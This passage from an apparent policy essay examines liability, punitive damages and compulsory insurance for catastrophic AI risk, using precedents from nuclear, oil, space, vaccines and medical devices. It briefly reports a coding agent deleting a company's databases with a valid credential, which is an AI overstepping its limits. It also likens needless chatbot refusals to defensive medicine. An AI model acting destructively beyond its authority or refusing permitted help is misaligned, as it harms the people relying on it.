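*State Farm* is also an unfavorable precedent for Polinsky and Shavell's rule. Utah's Supreme Court had justified the award partly because the insurer would be punished in at most 1 of every 50,000 cases. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the Campbells had suffered.

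*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is more favourable to Weil. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual harm, a ratio of 526 to 1. The main opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done, which is close to Weil's reasoning about near misses. It gave the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd but hits only a $10 pair of glasses, and said a jury could reasonably make him pay thousands of dollars.

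But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court explained that the potential harm in such cases must be harm to the plaintiff. A jury may consider the danger to other people when it decides how badly the defendant behaved, but it may not punish the defendant directly for injuring them. A patient from the clinical trial might seek punitive damages that reflect the chance that the catastrophe would have killed her too, but nearly all of the $10 trillion represents harm to other people.

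Weil suggests that a statute could meet much of the Court's concern by giving developers clear notice of what they might have to pay. Notice would help justify a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, since lack of fair warning was one of the Court's objections in *BMW*. It would not address the Court's objection in *Philip Morris* that a defendant cannot contest the claims of people who are not in the courtroom.

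A legislature might avoid that objection by turning the charge into a civil penalty that the state collects. The Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines would then apply. A court would have to decide whether a $10 billion penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence of creating a 1-in-10,000 risk of killing a million people.

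## Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Under punitive damages, a developer pays for catastrophic risk only after something has gone wrong. A legislature can instead require developers to insure against catastrophes, so that they pay for the risk every year, even if no catastrophe happens. Weil supports using both punitive damages and compulsory insurance.

In the earlier example, a developer with $2 billion in assets leaves out a $5 million precaution that would remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of $10 billion in harm. Suppose the law makes it buy $10 billion of cover. An insurer that can see the precaution should charge $10 million less to a developer that takes it, so the developer saves $5 million after paying for the precaution. With only $2 billion of compulsory cover, the precaution would cut the premium by $2 million and the expected loss of the developer's own assets by another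 $2 million. The total of $4 million is less than the precaution costs, so the developer would still leave it out.

### How an insurer can regulate

Besides adjusting the premium, an insurer can attach conditions to a policy. Some cyber insurers, for example, refuse to cover companies whose staff log in with only a password. An insurer can also inspect the companies it covers. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies that covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers who visit the plants, and it charges more where they find problems. Finally, an insurer can refuse cover. If the law forbids developers to operate without insurance, a developer that every insurer refuses must shut down.

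*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did and lobbied to make airbags compulsory.

An insurer can achieve more by requiring a precaution than by offering a discount for it, but only if the developer cannot switch to another insurer. Suppose the seller of a $2 billion policy insisted on the $5 million precaution. A rival could offer the same policy without that condition for $2 million more, and the developer would switch because the higher premium would be cheaper than the precaution.

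Insurance might also give some force to voluntary promises. Six companies signed the White House accord on internal controls in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the venture capitalist David Sacks later suggested that an insurer might, in some circumstances, refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem internally. The threat could make executives act on such reports or prefer not to receive them.

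### Why insurance may fail

People with insurance have less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Without insurance, a developer rich enough to pay the whole $10 billion takes the $5 million precaution, because that saves it an expected $10 million. If it buys full cover from an insurer that cannot tell whether it took the precaution, the developer pays the same premium either way and saves $5 million by skipping the precaution. An insurer can reduce the problem by making the developer pay part of each loss, but that part has to be large, at least half in this example.

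Insurers are likely to miss such precautions, because nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies that build them. If insurance were voluntary, the developers that knew their models were dangerous would be the most eager to buy it. Compulsory insurance removes that problem, but insurers still have to work out which developers to charge more.

To estimate the risk of an AI disaster, an insurer would have to model how one could happen, as insurers do for hurricanes and reactor accidents. A car insurer can study millions of crashes, but an insurer of frontier AI developers would have too few past losses to rely on. If each of five developers had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a $10 billion disaster, an insurer that covered all five would see one about every 200 years on average.

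Insurance is also difficult when many customers can suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million and will almost never pay more than $25 million. If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and only a fault in that model can harm them, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of having to pay $1 billion. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he worries about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

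### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most businesses that use AI rely on insurance policies that do not mention it. Aon estimates that these "silent" policies cover more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks. Courts tend to side with the customer when wording is ambiguous, but only after a dispute, and a think-tank report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) predicts many such disputes.

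Insurers have started to explicitly exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy doesn't cover bodily injury, property damage or wrongs such as defamation if generative AI caused them, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Verisk is considering another exclusion for AI agents. The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed wording that would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

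*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers' interest in AI exclusions was growing by August. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked their policies. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to buy elsewhere.

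Cyber insurers have moved the other way, and leading ones now promise to cover security failures caused by AI, though sometimes for much less than the policy's full limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for intrusions, but an AI agent can cause a loss without one. In April 2026 a coding agent used a valid credential to delete the databases of a company called PocketOS. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once.

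Insurance policies specific to AI are small by a frontier developer's standards. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, which is 0.5 per cent of the $10 billion harm in the example. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has a commercial reason to stress the shortage.

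But the developers' own disclosures support him. In October 2025 OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. It had also discussed setting up a captive, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. A captive is an insurer that a company owns, usually to insure itself, so the risk stays with the company. Anthropic was using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. When it filed to go public in October 2026, it warned investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

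Developers could not comply with a law that simply required them to buy billions of dollars of cover, because no one sells it. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s.

### Nuclear power

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they could not find affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, limited their liability, and promised $500 million of government money on top of the $60 million that private insurers were willing to provide. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with contributions from the industry.

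NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the current figures. After an accident that did $20 billion of damage to the public, the money would come from these sources:

1. The plant's insurer pays the first $500 million. Owners pay an average of $1.5 million a year per site for this cover.
2. The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total. They pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens.
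3. The owners pay a surcharge of up to 5 per cent, which adds about $750 million.
4. Nobody has to pay the remaining $3.7 billion. Congress decides whether to provide more relief.

An owner can pay its share of the second layer in annual instalments. The share is the same for every large reactor, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, so a well-run plant owes as much as a badly run one. The limit depends on how many reactors are in the scheme. There were 103 in 2005, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, and the limit has grown since then only because each reactor's share has risen.

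The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the main test of the scheme so far. Within days, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and they later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. No accident has required the second layer.

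A worse accident would exceed the limit. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after the Fukushima disaster would cost ¥13.5 trillion (about $120 billion), more than seven times what the American scheme could raise.

Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, and some now exclude AI. Victims of a nuclear accident can claim from a separate scheme, but there is no equivalent for people harmed by AI.

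### Oil tankers, space launches and vaccines

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The act makes a ship's owner and operator strictly liable for the clean-up and other losses. Owners or operators of ships above 300 gross tons (a measure of volume) need a Coast Guard certificate showing that they can pay up to a limit, through insurance, a guarantee or their own assets. The clubs that insure most of the world's ships refused to act as guarantors, because victims could then sue them directly. New firms were set up to provide the guarantees, so the clubs' refusal did not stop oil shipping.

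In 1990 the liability limit for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton. At that rate, the limit for the Exxon Valdez, which measured about 95,000 gross tons, would have been $114 million. Exxon spent more than $2 billion on the clean-up. Congress later set a higher limit for single-hull ships than for safer double-hull ships. The limit does not apply if gross negligence or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill. Victims can claim losses above the limit from a fund that the oil industry finances through a tax on each barrel.

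Private rocket companies must also buy insurance, but their regulator estimates the risk. For each licence, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates a maximum probable loss, set so that the chance of third-party losses exceeding it should be less than 1 in 10 million. The company must buy that much cover, up to $500 million. Under a 1988 law, the government pays for losses above the cover, up to a further $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, if Congress provides the money. The company bears any loss beyond that.

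Under this method, the required cover depends on the regulator's assumptions. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office found that the FAA still valued each casualty at $3 million, a figure from 1988. Other American regulators value a life at $10 million, which would more than triple the cover required for the same accident. The FAA can at least model where the debris from an exploding rocket would land, but no agency has a comparable model of what an escaped AI agent or an engineered virus would do.

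Congress created a compensation fund for childhood vaccine injuries in 1986 to keep the vaccines on the market. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had led two of its three American makers to stop selling it, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. The fund pays for injuries without proof of fault and is financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The health department keeps a table of injuries, and if a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination, the special court that hears the claims presumes that the vaccine caused it. A family can reject the court's award and sue the maker, but not over the vaccine's design.

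| Scheme | Who pays | Up to what sum | Who calculates the risk | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant's insurer, then all reactor owners equally | About $16 billion per accident | Insurers, for the first $500 million only | Congress decides on further relief |
| Oil tankers | The owner or its insurer | A sum per ton, with no limit after gross negligence | Insurers price the cover; Congress set the original limit | A fund financed by a tax on oil, up to $1 billion per spill in 1990 |
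| Space launch | The launch company's insurer | The maximum probable loss, at most $500 million | The FAA | The government, then the company |
| Childhood vaccines | Buyers of vaccines, through a tax | $250,000 for a death; $250,000 for pain and suffering, plus medical costs and lost earnings | Nobody prices each maker's risk | The family may sue the maker, with restrictions |

A vaccine maker pays the same tax per dose however safe its product is, so the tax gives it no incentive to improve safety. The vaccine scheme can do without that incentive because a regulator tests vaccines before anyone can sell them. Trout criticizes the oil fund's flat tax for lacking the same incentive, and says that such funds are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. A no-fault fund for AI would compensate victims who cannot prove how a model harmed them. But unless a regulator approved models before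 release, the fund would weaken developers' incentive to be careful without replacing it.

### Ninety-five reactors and five developers

*Catastrophic Liability (2025)* treats civilian nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but frontier AI has far fewer firms that could share a loss. A $15 billion loss split evenly would come to about $160 million for each of 95 reactors, compared with $3 billion for each of five AI developers.

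The largest developers could afford this. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so its share would be about 2 per cent of that. If each of the five paid $40 billion, the fund would reach $200 billion. But Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, and an AI catastrophe would probably frighten every developer's investors at once. Governments might also suspend the other developers' models, as Japan shut down its undamaged reactors after Fukushima. The developers would then owe the payments just when they were least able to make them. A single bankruptcy among the five would also remove a fifth of the fund.

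Sharing a loss equally also weakens each developer's incentive to prevent it. Suppose five rich developers agree to split any $10 billion loss, so that each pays $2 billion. The $5 million precaution now saves the developer that takes it only $2 million in expected payments, so the developer skips it, just as the developer with $2 billion in assets would. The precaution would save the other four $8 million between them, so they have good reason to require it, provided they can find out whether the developer has taken it.

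This problem is worse for nuclear plant owners, because the owner of a single reactor bears only about 1 per cent of a shared loss. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute showed them to the company's board and the regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

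Five developers with $2 billion each at stake would have a much stronger reason to watch one another, but they also compete. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so an inspector from another company was not a competitor. An AI developer that opened its training methods to four rivals would risk giving away its main advantage, so an inspectorate for AI would need its own staff and strict secrecy.

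### Trout's case for a narrow mandate

Cristian Trout's 2025 article is the most detailed attempt to work out when insurance makes an industry safer. He argues that insurance reduces harm if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates, and that this is possible only when something already makes firms less careful than they should be. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI and could gain from compulsory insurance, but he says it did not fund the article.

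The standard reason for requiring insurance is that a company may be unable to pay damages, but Trout thinks this matters little for companies as rich as Alphabet or Microsoft. He gives other reasons that apply to frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and each underinvests in safety research because competitors can copy the results. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident about rare dangers they have never experienced, and an annual premium makes them pay for those risks even if they think a disaster is unlikely.

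Whether insurers help depends on the insurer, the policy and the type of harm. In Trout's review of other industries, insurers put the most effort into a few large policies, especially those above about $100 million. They do best when they specialise in one industry or when the policyholders own the insurer (a mutual). They do badly with harms that emerge decades later, such as asbestos disease, and with crimes. Their weakness with crimes is a serious limitation for AI, because several of the worst scenarios involve criminals or terrorists.

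From this he derives two versions of compulsory insurance, one that he expects to achieve little and one that he recommends.

| | Mandate that would achieve little | Mandate Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | The few developers at the frontier |
| Against what | Many kinds of harm, with exclusions allowed | Specified catastrophes, including those insurers usually exclude |
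| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Who may insure them | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Insurers with high credit ratings, but no captives |
| Likely result | Insurers wait for claims to teach them the risk, and the largest developers insure themselves | One specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

The ban on captive insurers matters because a captive has the same interests as the company that owns it. On this point, Trout's proposal is stricter than the nuclear law, which allows self-insurance in the first layer of coverage, according to the statute's text on OpenJurist.

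Trout expects insurers to charge 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit per year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and expects most to refuse to go much past $500 million. Nuclear plants pay about 0.3 per cent. At the AI rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. An 8 per cent premium would cover a payout of the full policy limit every 12 or 13 years, which suggests insurers would be charging mostly for their own uncertainty.

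To make sure that cover is available, Trout proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, and threatening to force insurance companies into a joint pool if they do not. Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, which would narrow the gap in knowledge. But the mutual would have to discipline the companies that owned it, and they might all prefer low premiums and lenient inspections. The nuclear institute avoided this partly because the regulator stood ready to step in.

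### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

The 2025 article mostly leaves open what developers should be liable for. Trout answered that question in 2024, with a rule for what he calls critical AI occurrences. These are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have done so, and the law might define them by the amount of damage, by the type of weapon involved or by the infrastructure affected. For these events alone, he proposes three changes to ordinary liability:

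- Liability would be strict, and the developer would lose most defences, except where the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.
- It would be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer, not from deployers or users. Insurers would not have to hold money against the same disaster for several companies, so they could offer more cover.
- It would be limited. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers release less without making them more careful.

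Strict liability also gives an insurer better incentives. Under negligence, an insurer that covers the whole industry would want every developer to meet the industry's standard of care, but might oppose research that raised that standard, because its customers would then owe more in damages. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents whatever the standard is, so it gains from better safety methods.

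Exclusive liability is harder to defend. Trout argues that developers can reduce risk more cheaply than anyone else, and that this advantage grows as models become more autonomous. But a hospital or power company that connects an agent to critical equipment also affects how much harm a failure can cause, and exclusive developer liability would give it less reason to be careful.

A narrow trigger can also exclude real accidents. In the nuclear scheme, owners give up most of their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the regulator decided that Three Mile Island was not one. Trout's definition is better on this point because it includes near misses, though someone would have to judge which events came close enough to count.

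The strongest objection is to the cap. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap above its assets would not reduce that amount. This is correct for a developer with $2 billion in assets, but a $200 billion cap would protect Alphabet, whose equity exceeds that. Trout gives no data for his view that exposing such a company to larger losses would not make it more careful.

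Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of liability and property insurance in total. A less wealthy developer would have neither the insurance nor the assets to pay for harm between that amount and the cap. Trout proposes that the government insure the part that the market cannot, and charge developers according to their risk. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards. For the worst harms, the government's premium would work only as a tax on risk, and officials would have to estimate that risk to set it.

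### The sceptics

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarises it, competition gives insurers little reason to make their customers safer. If one insurer pays for research that halves a customer's risk, a rival that didn't pay for it can offer that customer a lower premium. Customers also resent being told what to do, and an insurer that gives bad safety advice may be liable for the consequences. Abraham and Schwarcz also deny that insurance prevents harm by making customers pay part of each loss, since that part is uninsured.

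Trout's mandate would address much of this objection, because a single compulsory insurer would have no rivals to copy its research or take its customers. Abraham and Schwarcz themselves accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

In 2025, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity, raised objections specific to AI. They found that cyber insurers set premiums largely by a company's size and sector, because they cannot measure how secure it is. Some insurers also cut costs by sending hacked customers to lawyers who keep damaging findings out of court, which reduces what the customer owes but does not make another attack less likely.

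Trout concedes that AI insurers will struggle to price each developer's risk, but argues that even a crude premium makes developers release less. If the premium rises with the number of users, for example, a developer has a reason to expand more slowly. But it would pay the same premium as a more careful competitor of the same size, so taking the $5 million precaution would not lower its premium. The insurer would have to know about the precaution and require it as a condition of cover.

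Insurers' record with rare disasters is mixed. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation. The leading government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of actual accidents found the insurers closer to the truth. This is good evidence that a specialised insurer can judge danger better than officials. But before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers included terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even with little data, but not one they have overlooked.

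He also takes seriously the worry that private regulation could stop the government from developing its own expertise. His mandate would require considerable government expertise, since officials would have to specify which catastrophes must be insured, set the amount of cover and check that the insurer could pay.

Evidence from pollution insurance partly supports both sides. The studies Trout reviews found that insurance against small, frequent leaks did little good and sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against rare disasters such as major oil spills made them more careful. A study of bonds posted by Texas oil drillers likewise found that requiring firms to guarantee payment in advance can reduce harm.

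## Whether liability makes firms safer

The examples so far assume that a firm weighs each precaution against the damages it expects to pay. Economists have studied how real firms respond to liability in several industries, but not yet in frontier AI, which has far fewer accidents to count.

### Toxic releases

The federal Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up hazardous waste. Many states passed similar laws, but only some made polluters strictly liable. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) used the differences between states to estimate the effect of strict liability, and found that it makes accidental releases less frequent and less severe. An earlier version (Alberini and Austin 1999) used each state's total releases from 1987 to 1995.

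The main weakness of this evidence is that states chose their own rules. Suppose one state has 100 releases a year, adopts strict liability and gets down to 80, while a cleaner state has 50 throughout and never adopts it. Comparing the two afterwards would make strict liability look as if it increased pollution. Austin and Alberini (2001) report that strict liability reduces releases, provided their model allows for pollution and the law to affect each other. The finding therefore depends on whether they have correctly explained why states adopted the rule. That is hard to do, because some states without strict liability may have had less money for environmental problems, or may have had other programmes that did the same job, as Alberini and Austin suggest in *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*.

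The effect also varied with firm size. In states with strict liability, smaller firms were associated with more releases, and Alberini and Austin suspect that these firms specialised in riskier processes. This fits the judgment-proof problem, in which a firm with little to lose can do dangerous work more cheaply than a rich one. The number of small firms had not necessarily grown, so the evidence that risky work shifted to them is indirect. If the same happened in AI, strict liability might make Alphabet more careful while a thinly funded company took over the work Alphabet considered too risky.

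### Texas drillers who had to post bonds

Texas tried to solve this problem in its oil industry, where four-fifths of companies earned about $1 million a year or less. A bankrupt driller can leave behind unplugged wells, which may leak into groundwater. A 2001 law made every driller obtain a bond, a guarantee that somebody else would pay if the driller didn't. The guarantors based their prices on each driller's finances and safety record, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains.

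Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured what happened after the bond requirement took effect in March 2002. Each company had to comply only when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state regulator had assigned. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of companies that already needed a bond with the output of those that did not yet need one, in the same month and at the same oil price. His data cover 10,489 operators. The table uses figures from his *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*.

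| Outcome | Before the bond rule | After it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms: share leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms: share leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Orphan wells per lease, among departing firms | About 0.08 | About 0.025 |
| Orphan wells left by departing firms each month | About 16 | About 3 |

Small firms that stayed also produced about 5 per cent less once they had a bond. Much of the industry's safety gain came from a change in who drilled. In the year the rule took effect, small firms transferred about 13 per cent of their most productive leases to other operators, compared with 4 per cent in the years around it. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

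Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23 per cent, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, by about 69 per cent. These two figures are less reliable than the output figures, because Boomhower measures the changes from the law's passage in June 2001 and cannot use the staggered deadlines. Anything else that changed in Texas that summer could have contributed. He checked every rule the regulator introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002 and found the others mostly procedural. When he compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such rule, the estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51 per cent, and the margin of error includes a fall of only about 5 per cent.

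High bond prices may also have led more small firms to leave than otherwise would have. Bonds became more expensive after the attacks of September 2001, according to supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the rule, whose arguments appear in the House Research Organization's *HB 2020*.

The drillers were already liable for their pollution before 2001, so the study measures the effect of making them able to pay. This makes it the best evidence for compulsory insurance of the kind Trout proposes. It also suggests that a bond can drive out the worst operators without covering the whole harm, though somebody still has to pay for the rest. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* found that the money set aside in 15 states covers less than 2 per cent of the projected clean-up, which would cost governments about $151 billion.

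Firms may also look for ways around their obligations. Plugging an oil well can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so companies often keep a well producing a little oil instead, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). Similarly, if a law applied only to released models, an AI developer could avoid it by running a dangerous model indefinitely for its own staff.

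### Patients who cannot sue

Liability can also make people take precautions that protect only the defendant. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over careless treatment in a military hospital, but their families can, and anyone can sue a civilian hospital. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber 2019) used these differences to study this, along with the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health.

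The researchers found that hospital care cost about 5 per cent less when the patient could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients. On a $20,000 hospital stay, the right to sue would add about $1,000. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, they said that much of the difference seemed to come from diagnostic tests.

Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", and their comparison within military hospitals has a weakness. A soldier's wife who sues over her treatment there has to sue the federal government, not the doctor, so the doctor has less to fear from a lawsuit than a civilian doctor would. The full effect of liability on doctors could therefore be larger than 5 per cent. Military doctors also remain subject to professional discipline, so the study does not show how they would act if nobody held them to account.

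An unnecessary refusal by a chatbot is like an unnecessary test ordered by a doctor. A developer that fears suits from patients may train its model to respond to every medical question by recommending a doctor. This would reduce its legal risk, but some patients who can't afford a doctor would be worse off.

For similar reasons, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) judge that product liability has limited benefits and high costs, and that it is often unwarranted, especially for products subject to strong market forces and regulation. Their argument concerns harm to customers, who can buy from somebody else if a manufacturer gets a bad reputation. An outsider such as Hugging Face cannot apply that pressure because it is not buying the product, and no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. Their argument is therefore much weaker against suits by outsiders than against suits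 by paying users.

### Liability and research

Liability gives a company a reason to invent safer products, but it also makes new products more expensive to sell. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared manufacturing firms with different liability costs and found that either effect can be stronger. At low to moderate costs, more liability went with more innovation, and at very high costs it went with less. For the average firm in the sample, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, for example from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

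This evidence comes from large American firms in the 1980s, all observed at one time. Firms with higher liability costs may have done more research for some other reason, such as making more complicated products. A 2017 study by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used a different method and also suggests that liability encourages innovation. When states made it harder to sue doctors, patenting of medical devices fell significantly, perhaps because doctors had less reason to want safer equipment.

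The two economists then looked for conditions under which liability has the opposite effect, and found them in an industry where suppliers of a raw material became the targets.

### DuPont and the jaw implants

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and it filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had sold Vitek about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars.

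DuPont stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced many similar suits over silicone breast implants, withdrew in 1992. About 60 per cent of suppliers in one survey were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason. The materials went into heart valves and pacemakers as well as jaw implants, and many device makers had no other source.

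Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the damage by counting patents. They sorted 46,645 American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 into narrow technical categories, left out jaw and breast implants, and compared the remaining implant categories with other devices. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but implant patenting then fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices. Patenting of the plastics themselves did not fall, because medical implants had always been a negligible part of the suppliers' business.

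Lower demand from frightened patients does not seem to explain the fall in patenting. Hospital records show no significant drop in implant operations, and foreign device makers, who could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, cut their patenting less than American ones did. The value of the lost patents is harder to determine. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this does not fully count the injuries that some of them would have caused, as Vitek's implant did after it had looked like a breakthrough.

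Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects a supplier of materials from liability if the supplier took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material was not defective. Implant patenting recovered over the next four or five years, though the statistical evidence for the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the decline. By then, device makers had also found other suppliers and offered them better insurance.

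### Model developers as suppliers

Galasso and Luo name artificial intelligence as another field where liability could lead suppliers to withdraw. They expect this when large firms sell an essential input to many industries, when many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and when the risk is too uncertain to insure or to divide by contract. All three conditions often hold when start-ups build products on frontier models.

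Suppose a developer earns $200,000 a year from start-ups that use its model in medical tools. It expects one lawsuit every 20 years over a tool that injures patients, and each suit would cost $10 million to fight. The expected cost is $500,000 a year, so the developer loses money on these customers even if it wins every case. The start-ups would have to pay two and a half times as much to cover the lawsuits. If they can't, the developer will forbid medical uses and give up the $200,000 a year, and the start-ups will lose their business.

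This supports Ball's objection that litigation hurts developers even when they win. Ordinary tort law generally protects suppliers of sound raw materials, so DuPont already had a good defence, but the cost and uncertainty of using that defence drove suppliers away. A rule that lets courts dismiss weak cases early may therefore matter more to developers than one that lets developers win at trial.

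But DuPont could do very little to make a jaw implant safer, other than refuse to supply the plastic. A model developer can retrain its model, watch how customers use it and close their accounts. Lawsuits against a developer could improve safety more, and cause fewer withdrawals, than the lawsuits against DuPont did. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also charge a hospital more than a bookshop, or require it to carry insurance. It was difficult for DuPont to charge different prices for different uses, because its customers could buy the same plastic from wholesalers. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position than DuPont, because it cannot withdraw the model after releasing it.

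Withdrawal is also sometimes the right result. If fear of liability led developers to stop helping anonymous users with dangerous virology, few people would regret the lost patents.

A compromise between Ball's exemption and full liability could follow the 1998 act. A developer that took no part in designing a customer's product would be protected from suits over faults in that product, but would remain liable for defects in its model. If a start-up connected a sound model to the wrong patient records, only the start-up would pay. If the model invented a dosage, the developer could be liable. Courts would still have to decide whether the model or the product was at fault, which is much harder with a model than with a piece of plastic. The start-up would also need insurance, because patients get nothing if the supplier is exempt and the manufacturer goes bankrupt, as Vitek did.

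The effects of a lawsuit may also be narrower when the defendant is the product's own maker. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied such suits against leading medical device firms. Afterwards, the defendants and other firms selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device, and patenting did not slow.

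### What AI developers changed after lawsuits

The clearest responses by AI companies followed the suits by Megan Garcia and by Adam Raine's parents. Character.AI announced new protections for minors within a day of Garcia's suit in October 2024. On 29 October 2025, it said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November.

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls for ChatGPT a week later and released them on 29 September. In October it said that, by its own measurements, an update had reduced unwanted replies in sensitive mental health conversations by 65 to 80 per cent.

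The announcements came so soon after the lawsuits that the suits probably had some influence on them. The suits may have affected the timing more than the substance, since parental controls take more than a week to build and OpenAI said it was already working on them.

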